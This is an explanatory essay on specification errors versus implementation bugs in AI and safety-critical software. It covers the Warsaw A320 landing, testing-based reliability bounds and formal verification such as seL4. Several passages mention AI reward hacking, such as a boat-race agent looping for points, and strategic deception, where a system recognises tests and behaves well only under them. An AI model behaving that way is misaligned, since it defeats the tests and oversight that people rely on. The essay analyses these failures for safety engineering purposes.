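# Whether a bug-free AI system can still contain serious design mistakes

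## What counts as a bug and what counts as a design mistake

A software bug, in the narrow sense, is a departure from a program's specification, the statement of how the program must behave. A program without such bugs can still do harm if the people who wrote the specification left out a situation, believed something false about the world, or asked for something other than what users need. AI systems built by machine learning add another difficulty, because nobody writes down most of their behaviour in advance. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples, and the resulting rule may match the intended one only in familiar cases.

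Whether a bug-free AI system can contain serious design mistakes therefore depends partly on how "bug" is defined, and under the narrow definition it can. It is harder to determine how often such mistakes survive testing and proof, how much damage they do, and whether anyone can find them beforehand. Evidence on these questions comes from the theory of testing, audits of software that engineers had proved correct, accident investigations and experiments on trained models. These fields use the same words differently, so it helps to fix a vocabulary first. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has a good one.

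### World, specification and requirement

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the scheme in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) explains the same ideas using a lift as an example.

A requirement, R, is a condition that people want to be true in the world, such as a lift coming to a floor when someone presses the button there. The computer interacts with the world only through a motor switch and some floor sensors, so it has no direct contact with the car's position. A specification, S, covers only the switch and sensors. For example, it may require the computer to run the motor upward until the floor's sensor turns on, then switch the motor off. A set of domain assumptions, W (for "world"; Jackson writes E, for "environment"), connects S to R. In his example, the sensor turns on when the car is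 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch short, which is near enough.

In general, the designers need

W, S ⊢ R

where the turnstile ⊢ means that R follows by logic from W and S, with no further knowledge of the world. The program has a separate job, which is to satisfy S. If the program does so, W is true and the deduction is valid, people get what they need.

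This can fail in three ways. First, the program may depart from S, for example by switching the motor off at the wrong sensor, which is an implementation bug. Second, W may be false. If a worn brake lets the car coast 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high and passengers trip, although every instruction ran as written. Third, W may be true but S wrong or incomplete, because the people who wrote S misread what people needed or never thought of the situation. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) describes a real example, a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk. Probably nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

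The worn brake and the stationary robot are both specification errors, because the system meets its specification and the requirement still fails. Separating them from implementation bugs is useful in practice because programmers can't find both kinds of error in the same way. Jackson's split lets programmers work from S without knowing anything about lifts. A programmer working this way could find the wrong sensor, but couldn't find the worn brake however long they studied the code, because the code contains nothing about the brake.

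W also has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and Jackson warns that new systems change traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are very hard to predict. A domain assumption that is true when an engineer checks it can be false a year after installation, partly because the system has changed the domain.

In this scheme, verification is checking that the system meets S. Engineers can test the system on some inputs, or use formal verification, which applies machine-checked mathematics to cover every input within a model of the system. Validation is checking that S and the system serve R, which means comparing W with the world and finding out what people need. "It passed its tests" is a much weaker claim than "it is correct in all circumstances", because tests cover only the situations the test writers drew on, called the test distribution. Even a program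 that meets S on every possible input is correct only relative to S, and verifying it won't reveal that W is false. The mistake stays latent, meaning that it is present but has no effect until a situation triggers it.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died. Besides its wheel brakes the aircraft had reverse thrust from the engines and ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Either of these can be disastrous if it opens in flight, so the aircraft's automatic logic locked both until sensors indicated a landing. The crew had no override. With the thresholds from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*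 (1994), the case goes into the scheme like this:

- **R:** once the aircraft is on the runway and the crew has selected spoilers and reverse thrust, both deploy without delay. In the air, neither does.
- **S:** deploy the spoilers, if selected, when both main landing-gear struts are compressed (at least 6,300 kg on each) or both main wheels turn at a speed above 72 knots. Deploy the reversers, if selected, when both main struts are compressed.
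- **W1:** an aircraft in the air does not produce those readings.
- **W2:** an aircraft on the runway produces them almost at once. *This premise failed.*

The right main leg touched down 770 m past the start of a 2,800 m runway. The pilot was banking to the right against a crosswind, and the recorders show the left leg touching nine seconds and 755 m later. Only then did the lock release. The spoilers were fully open at about 1,680 m and the reversers reached full power at about 1,900 m. (The wheel brakes had a test of their own, on which the commission's text is inconsistent: 80% of a computed reference speed in one section, 72 knots in two others.)

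Water was only part of the reason. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes and came in fast, because the crew had added speed as a precaution against windshear, a sudden change of wind. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, a numerical reconstruction of the landing, the aeronautical engineer Clive Leyman (1996), who had past connections with Airbus, estimated that at 149 knots the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both struts takes 12.6 tonnes. The load condition would therefore have failed for about four seconds even with the wings level, and the bank extended the delay to nine. Spoilers exist to put weight on the wheels, so using that weight as one of their two triggers was awkwardly circular.

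The other trigger was wheel spin. The commission thought that the tyres were aquaplaning, riding on a film of rainwater, probably from the beginning of the landing roll. A tyre that is aquaplaning may never spin up. Leyman gave this effect more weight than the commission did, but he also described the logic differently. He wrote that one main wheel on the ground, turning fast enough, would have released both the spoilers and the reversers. According to the commission, both wheels had to turn, and wheel spin could release only the spoilers. If the commission is right, a left wheel still in the air would have kept the spoilers from deploying on a dry runway too. The commission's description seems more reliable, since Leyman was working from its report and his own estimates.

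O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements*, from a software engineering textbook, says that the program in the Warsaw accident had no errors but its specification was incomplete. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld had earlier suggested that there may have been a failure of requirements specification. The commission did not use these terms. It attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, including landing with far too much tailwind when they could still have gone around, and listed the aircraft's design among the factors that affected their actions.

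These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. By Leyman's figures, the logic could have handled airspeeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 knots above, and the aircraft came over the runway at 29 knots above. The aircraft's designers could fairly reply that W2 was true of landings flown within the limits. But W then also assumes that pilots in gusty wind will stay within those limits or exceed them by no more than three knots, and that assumption was false on the day. Either way, the false premise is about the world, and the program is not at fault.

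It is less certain how much the delay mattered. In Leyman's table, the aircraft stops at 2,745 m, just inside the runway, if only the delay is removed. His text gives 2,510 m for the same change, but in the table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. Flying at the manual's limits would have stopped the aircraft at 2,225 m. Leyman did not think it useful to pick out a single cause.

The repairs fit the scheme fairly well. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, which would change S. Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa told crews to use less than full flap in extreme weather. Using less flap reduces lift, which makes W2 true again. Nobody proposed correcting the code, because it already matched its specification.

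### What changes with a trained model

The Warsaw logic can be stated in two sentences, and an engineer can check a program against them. A trained model seldom comes with a comparable specification. Hollander, founder of Foretellix, which sells verification tools for autonomous vehicles, describes the process for "end-to-end" driving, where a single learned system does nearly everything from sensing to steering. Teams begin with almost no specification. In effect, they ask for a system that imitates good human drivers but drives more safely, then add scenarios and checks as problems turn up. Those accumulated checks come to serve as the specification.

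Without a line-by-line statement for the system to violate, mistakes can be in the objective, which is the score that training tries to increase, or in the data. As an example of the first, Hollander cites a game-playing agent that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in loops because its score rewarded that. As an example of the second, he cites a chatbot that stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users tended to express more negativity than Americans, so their feedback reflected national manners as well as the quality of the answers.

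The third place is the learned rule. A driving model's training examples might show pedestrians only at marked crossings. "Slow down for pedestrians" and "slow down at crossings when someone is there" would fit those examples equally well, so both rules would get the same score. If the model learns the wrong one and competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It can happen even when the objective is exactly what the designers wanted.

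The training code can run without fault in all of these cases. It computes the score its developers chose, on the data they supplied, and adjusts the model to raise that score. A programmer checking the code against its specification would find nothing to fix. The term "design mistake" is useful here because it covers specification errors, badly chosen objectives or data, and learned rules that are not the intended ones.

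The line between design mistakes and implementation bugs can be blurry. Suppose that after an accident, the team writes down "slow down for pedestrians anywhere" and retrains the model, but the new model still fails on some dark road. Because the model now departs from a written statement, the failure is technically an implementation bug, although the identical failure a month earlier was not. It seems odd for the classification to depend on the date of a document. It makes more sense to keep calling the failure a design mistake, because there is still no faulty line of code and the remedy is still different data or a different objective.

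### The quarrel over the word "bug"

Hollander uses the word "bug" broadly, to include a "spec bug", which he defines as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". He suspects that spec bugs are the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. He also applies the idea to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Much of the worry there is about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by means its designers would reject. Hollander claims that a process able to find bugs repeatedly, including spec bugs, can mostly fix the more innocent variant of reward hacking, which consists of shortcuts like the looping boat. He excludes the more serious variant, strategic deception, in which a system schemes against the people overseeing it.

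He argues by analogy with human developers. The people who overlooked the wheelchair never thought of that case and settled on something simpler, but they were not cheating. He argues that a model that learns a bad shortcut is in much the same position, and that repeated automatic penalties for bad shortcuts will often generalise to the behaviour people want.

Calling these failures bugs therefore implies that engineers can find them with the methods they use for bugs, such as coverage-driven verification (running very many varied scenarios and tracking which kinds remain untried). Excluding deception is sensible, because testing methods assume that behaviour under test is a sample of behaviour in use, and a system that recognises tests and behaves well in them breaks that assumption. The optimistic half is weaker, because Hollander supports it with professional experience and the analogy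 but gives no measurements of how often the penalties generalise, and he has a commercial interest in the answer. He also concedes that spec bugs are obvious after discovery but impossible to list in advance. An automatic penalty needs a check that detects the shortcut, and a person or a search procedure has to come up with that check.

At the other extreme, Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails* argues that software never fails, because a failure is an event that makes a working component stop working. Fan blades can fail in this sense, but a program always does what its instructions make it do. If the result is a disaster, the design was flawed from the first minute of deployment. The essay also criticizes the habit of treating design errors like worn parts. For example, if a database has a 20% chance of failing in a year, adding a backup copy appears to reduce the risk to 4% (0.2 ×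 0.2). But if certain commands make the database fill its disk, both copies may receive those commands and fill up together. Redundancy protects against independent breakdowns but does very little about a mistake that both copies share.

That is a good point, and it applies to every specification error, but the slogan is too coarse for sorting mistakes. The essay lists the Mars Climate Orbiter, where one module used pounds of force against the documented guidance while the rest of the spacecraft used newtons, alongside the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software pushed the nose down as designed after a sensor failed. Both programs did what their instructions made them do, but so does every program, including those full of implementation bugs. The observation therefore cannot separate code that departs from its specification from code that faithfully meets a bad one. The essay also keeps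 the word "bug" and estimates that programmers add one for every 10 to 100 lines of code.

From here on, "implementation bug" means only a departure of the program from its specification, and "bug-free" means free of such bugs. A "specification error" is what Hollander calls a spec bug, and it is one kind of design mistake. None of these labels implies that the mistake is easy to find.

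## What a record of passed tests can show

Testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970. This is mostly because tests cover so few of the possible inputs. A function that takes one 64-bit integer has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a test suite may try a few thousand, so the function can be wrong on any of the rest. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, gives the example of the binary search in Java's standard library, which contained an arithmetic overflow for nearly a decade because the test inputs were never large enough to trigger it.

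Dijkstra's remark is about certainty, but people who release a system usually settle for a low probability of failure. A clean test record can support a claim that the probability is low. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how software can have a failure probability even though it never wears out. The program doesn't change, but its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so a flaw in it causes failures at unpredictable times.

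### The bound from a clean record

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of situations, and testers draw n situations independently from the same mix that it will meet in use. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. By the usual convention, luck that comes up less than 5% of the time is too much to believe in, so the largest p still compatible with a clean record satisfies

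(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 situations. This means that if the true rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The probability that the rate is below one in 1,000 need not be 95%, because it also depends on what they had reason to believe before testing.

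A record of passed tests is good evidence for modest reliability targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). About 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure, and a determined team could run that many.

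Rare flaws in large services are harder to catch by testing. A flaw that one case in a million triggers has about a 90% chance of going undetected in 100,000 random tests, since (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. In a service that handles ten million cases a day, the same flaw appears about ten times a day, probably for the first time within a few hours of launch. The test record was accurate, but 100,000 tests without a failure only put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, which would allow up to 300 failures a day in this service. For a 95% chance of catching the flaw, the testers would have needed to run three million cases, as many as the service handles in about seven hours.

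Real software contains flaws this rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. The owner of one computer will almost certainly never see such a fault. Across ten thousand computers running the same program, each of these faults would show up about twice a year.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

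A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Even at that rate, the probability that one such system fails catastrophically during the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft is about 0.1, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The same bound applies to running time, with hours in place of n, so demonstrating this target takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years for one copy of the system.

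Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight, and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

They also looked at the usual ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how fast a program improves as programmers fix it. In an experiment they reanalysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and encountering the last one would take 340,000 years on average. Another is faster testing, which helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second,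 a program that receives one input a day could complete the necessary tests in 16 months. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Another way around the problem is redundancy, where separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification and the system takes a vote. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could be combined into an excellent system. However, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also can't confirm independence at the reliability levels that matter. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10⁵ hours, and two of them fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and a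 team that then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the matter from the other end, by asking what a failure-free period predicts about the next one. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. They start from a prior, meaning a belief held before the test, that gives every value of λ equal weight. After t₀ hours without failure, high values of λ have lost most of their weight, and the updated belief has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the updated belief gives

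P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. Raising that chance to 95% would require 19,000 hours without a failure beforehand.

They admit that the flat prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually have some grounds for expecting a program to work. So they also worked backwards from a requirement to a prior that would meet it. If the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours after passing a thousand-hour test, one such prior already gives it a 46% chance. Passing the test raises that to 50%. Anyone who is confident after such a short test must have been nearly as confident before it.

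The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, which are trained systems. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars are at least as safe in that respect.

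Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, calls the 400-year figure silly and asks why the fleet has only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, he gets 14 years. At that rate, 275 million miles would take just over five months. He is right that the fleet size was arbitrary, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has in effect already released them, so the public would be taking part in the test. Strigini, whom Jones quotes, defends the calculation as a best case. The calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use changes, which is normally false, but a safety claim that fails even on that assumption is certainly too optimistic.

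### Situations the tests leave out

All these figures assume that the tests come from the same mix of situations as use. If the mixes differ somewhat, a weaker bound still holds. If no situation is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing, and 3/n becomes 3r/n. As a situation becomes rarer in the tests, r grows. If the tests cannot include a situation that occurs in use, r is infinite and there is no bound. Two systems that differ only in how well they handle that situation are equally likely to pass every test, so a pass is no reason to prefer either. A million simulated landings within the manual's speed limits would not have shown how the Warsaw aircraft's logic behaves at 29 knots above the normal approach speed.

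Engineers can often predict how a physical structure will hold up in untested conditions by testing it under more stress than it will face in use, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this does not work for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events and has no quantity like weight for testers to increase. A trained model often behaves sensibly in situations that nobody tested, but the reason to expect this has to come from knowledge of how the model generalises, not from more tests of the same kind.

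An AI system can perform worse in use than in the laboratory. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that it necessarily will, because any data set covers a finite part of a world with unlimited possibilities. That claim is too strong, since testers can choose cases harder than those in use. Amrollahi and colleagues report that when other researchers added more tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems for AI models, roughly a third of the solutions that had previously passed now failed. The original tests had not covered the flaws in those solutions.

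### When nothing checks for the failure

A test also needs a way to decide whether the system's response was right. Software engineers call this the oracle, and the difficulty of getting a good one is the oracle problem. The problem matters a great deal for specification errors, because test writers usually take their checks from the specification and are unlikely to check for a requirement it omits.

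If the system fails with probability p and the oracle detects a failure with probability d, each test exposes the flaw with probability pd, so n passed tests put a bound of about 3/n on pd rather than on p. If the oracle detects one failure in ten, the bound on p is ten times higher, about 30/n. When a requirement is missing, d is zero, and the tests pass however often the failure occurs. If testers had put a wheelchair user in front of the delivery robot that blocked the sidewalk, but had checked only that the robot touched nobody, the stationary robot would have passed.

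A person watching the trial might well have objected. Human observers apply requirements that nobody has written down, so they are useful at trials, but they can't watch millions of automated runs. Butler and Finelli observed that checking a program's answers often takes much longer than running the program.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how much work an oracle can involve. Its example is a monitor that watches a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. If the monitor allows a movement, analysts can often look at what happened next. If it brakes, they can't, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what the car and the other road users would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on the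 model they use. Somebody must also first write down the safety condition that defines a right answer, and a danger missing from that condition would be logged as a success. The paper treats the resulting labels as credible and does not include uncertainty about them in its calculations.

### Adding other grounds for confidence

Besides test results, engineers know how the system works, who built it and what happened to similar systems. A calculation that ignores this knowledge will overestimate how many tests are needed. Bayesian methods can include it, but they ordinarily need a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people have beliefs that detailed, so analysts often choose a mathematically convenient prior. When a test has produced no failures, the result can depend heavily on that choice.

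In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this figure". The method then uses the complete prior that gives the least favourable answer while agreeing with those beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to RAND's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They supposed that a company aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and that an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that it has succeeded. The worst-case prior puts the other 10% of belief on the car being very slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the unacceptable possibility that takes the most driving to rule out.

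The assessor begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough and wants 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. The evidence has to multiply the starting odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence has to multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles without a death, considerably more than RAND's figure.

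Less driving is needed, but only because of the assessor's prior belief. An assessor who already held the desired conclusion with 95% confidence would need no driving at all. With only this prior belief, no amount of driving can support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the company's original goal.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many more miles a car would need in a new city after 69 million miles without a death in the old one. If the assessor is 99% confident that the car will be no more dangerous there, the car needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply to a software update if the doubt is about the new version instead of the new city. Under a stricter rule in the 2021 report *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, tests count towards a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software.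 Either rule is demanding for developers who retrain their system every few weeks.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, estimate the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. They avoid the word "correct" because correctness is relative to detailed requirements, which are often wrong.

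Their starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. Channel A is a software system of about 100,000 lines, which had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Channel B is much simpler and hard-wired. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be a mistake, because a demand that defeats one is likely to be difficult for the other too. But whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. The system can fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect, which gives

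P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

when both probabilities on the right are known. If each were one in 1,000, the system would fail at most once in a million demands. To show that by testing alone would take three million clean demands.

It is hard to justify the one in 1,000 for B. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* explores one source of evidence, the operating record of earlier, similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 analysis suggests how long that record would need to be. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. Reaching 99.9% takes 998 successes, and all of them would have to come from projects that resemble the new one.

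Littlewood and Rushby concede that the critical properties in the safety documents may be wrong, and that assessors have to allow for this. The probability that B is imperfect must therefore include a guess at how often people who write such documents overlook something. Passing tests whose checks come from the same documents does not reduce that part of the probability.

### Recent work on AI systems

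Grounds for a strong prior are hard to find for a system built by machine learning. Zhao and colleagues look for them outside the learned part, in simple safety subsystems that, for example, bring the car to a stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is sensible, though simple logic can also rest on a false assumption about the domain, as the Warsaw interlock's did.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows more precisely how much the conclusion depends on the prior. Its intended uses include protection functions in autonomous vehicles. Salako and Muhammad asked how many demands a system must handle without failure to give a 99% chance that it will also handle the next 46. With a flat prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the amounts of belief that the flat prior places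 on failure rates below one in a million and below one in 10,000, and took the worst prior consistent with both. The answer rose to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the rest of the flat prior's shape, which nobody had justified. They also warn that small departures from independence between demands can change the results significantly, which is a concern for driving, where one moment closely resembles the next.

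Salako and Muhammad's 2026 work on the self-driving monitor deals with poor records. A log may show that the monitor failed but not whether it braked unnecessarily or missed a real danger. They found that seemingly cautious interpretations of such a log can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The log in their worked example is synthetic, so it illustrates the method but gives no evidence about any particular car.

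*CUBICS* (2026) describes a method that estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of driving situation and updates it as evidence comes in. Separate estimates can reveal poor performance in, say, heavy rain at night, which thousands of easy miles can hide in a mileage total. They also show where evidence is thin, because a category with few tests gets an uncertain estimate. But somebody has to define the categories first, and a situation that nobody thought of won't have its own category.

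## What a proof of correctness can show

Formal verification can cover every permitted input, including those that no test has tried, so it is much stronger evidence against implementation bugs than any feasible number of tests. Whether it is also evidence against design mistakes depends on exactly what the engineers prove. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about this question since the 1970s.

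### From a model to a checked proof

Engineers begin with a mathematical model of the system, which defines what each instruction does to the computer's memory. They state a property that should hold for every permitted input. This property usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. Someone then proves that the model has the property, often with the help of software. Finally, a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic.

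Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the core of a proof checker can be small enough for people to examine closely. A proof from an unreliable AI model is as good as one from a careful mathematician once a sound checker has accepted it.

The overflow in Java's binary search, which tests missed for nearly a decade, shows the difference from testing. A binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle and discarding the half that can't contain it. To find the middle, the program needs the midpoint of two positions, `low` and `high`. The obvious way is to add them and halve the sum, but Java stores such numbers in 32 bits, so the largest is 2,147,483,647 and a bigger sum wraps round to a negative number. A safer version, with its conditions, is:

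```
requires   0 <= low <= high <= 2147483647
mid = low + (high - low) / 2
ensures    low <= mid <= high
```

The proof starts from the precondition, which implies that `high - low` is between 0 and 2,147,483,647, so the subtraction can't overflow. Half the difference, rounded down, is between 0 and `high - low`. Adding `low` therefore gives a number between `low` and `high`, which fits in 32 bits because `high` does.

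Those steps cover about 2.3 billion billion pairs of positions. A programmer who tried to prove the original version correct would get stuck at the bug, because they would have to show that `low + high` never exceeds 2,147,483,647. That doesn't follow from the precondition, and it is false if both positions are 1.5 billion.

But the postcondition is weak. A program that set `mid = low` would satisfy it too. A search built on that program would still give the right answers, but it would look at one item at a time and might take a billion steps where about thirty would do. The proof would be valid, because nobody had stated that `mid` should be near the middle. *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, gives the extreme case of a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". A single step of logic proves that any program meets it. Such a proof is vacuous, and *Fetzer* concludes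 that people must check the specification as well.

### The seL4 kernel and its assumptions

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. seL4's developers completed the main proof in 2009. According to seL4's own description, it shows that the C code of every verified configuration behaves precisely as the specification describes "and nothing more". This rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

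For some configurations, they also proved that the binary code running on the processor matches the C code. Other theorems cover security and show that an application can't change data without authorisation, take resources away from other applications or learn their secrets. These theorems are more useful than the main one for finding design mistakes, because they test the specification itself. If the specification had allowed one application to overwrite another, the integrity proof would have failed even though the code matched the specification perfectly. This works only for mistakes that conflict with a property somebody thought to state.

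All of these theorems rest on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct, including the parts that manage the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it or run it outside its operating conditions.
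- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or don't misbehave.
- The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak. Only the confidentiality theorem needs this.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. For example, an application may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and the model omits timing. The confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. The proof is also weaker in its treatment of virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that separates programs. The developers had to work out which conditions the kernel must meet for their simplified picture of memory to hold, and the proof checker could not verify that they had listed them all.

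The proof also depends on the assumptions that the underlying logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL, the main proof checker, worked correctly on this proof. The developers think the other assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble, which seems right.

One advantage of formal verification is that it produces a list like this. Ordinary software rests on similar assumptions, but nobody has written them down. With seL4, reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces of code and some assumptions about hardware. The developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years, although small defects have turned up in the parts that the proofs don't cover.

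They still run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some of these cover the assumptions, but others run on verified code to check whether the kernel's interface is what the developers intended. The proof can't replace this validation because, as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* puts it, formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

### Proofs that nobody reads

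Thirty years before the seL4 proof, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, simplified it and used the result in other work, not merely because someone has written out a chain of deductions. This process can take years. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw.

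"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that proofs about programs are too long and dull to get the scrutiny that mathematicians give each other's proofs. "Nobody is going to run into a friend's office with a program verification", it says, so people would have to accept these proofs on blind faith or not at all. The paper also argues that it is impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough to do a real task. It predicts that even if someone built an automatic verifier, it would never report success on a real program.

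seL4 refutes the prediction, and proof checkers answer most of the argument behind it. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both proof and testing, gives the sizes. The original seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that it matched its specification had around 165,000 lines. Few people would read that for pleasure, but with a trustworthy checker nobody has to. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code), shows what is left for a human reader. Of its 42,000 lines, about 32,000 are proof and 6,000 are the compiler itself. The other 4,000 or so define what programs in each language mean. A sceptical reader can skip most of the proof, but if those definitions are wrong, the theorem is about the wrong languages.

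Another of their objections held up better for a long time. Real programs change constantly, and the critics saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than starting again. Donaldson notes that after the seL4 team added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guesses that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs, and for most systems the proofs would have cost more than the bugs they prevented.

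AI has largely changed that. Donaldson says the writing of formal proofs changed sharply with the leading models of late 2025. With their help, he quickly produced a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before. He also points to growing evidence that language models can repair proofs after the code changes. If they can, the 1979 argument about modified programs "would then lose much of its force". In November 2026, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had made formal verification mainstream. He mentions one project that involved a billion lines of AI-written proof code.

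De Millo and colleagues made a different objection, which more proofs cannot answer. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so someone has to move from one to the other informally, and a checker starts only after that step. Shape of Code's *formal methods and llm generated mathematical proofs* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where Lean may correctly accept an AI-written proof of a statement that differs from the question asked.

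They also pointed out that a program's agreement with its specification is useful evidence only if people derived the two independently. In practice, engineers who see a mismatch change whichever is easier to change. The problem is worse if one AI model writes both, since it may misread a request the same way twice and then prove that the two misreadings agree. Donaldson therefore advises special care before using AI to write specifications as well as proofs, and thinks that reviewing and testing specifications now matters more than ever.

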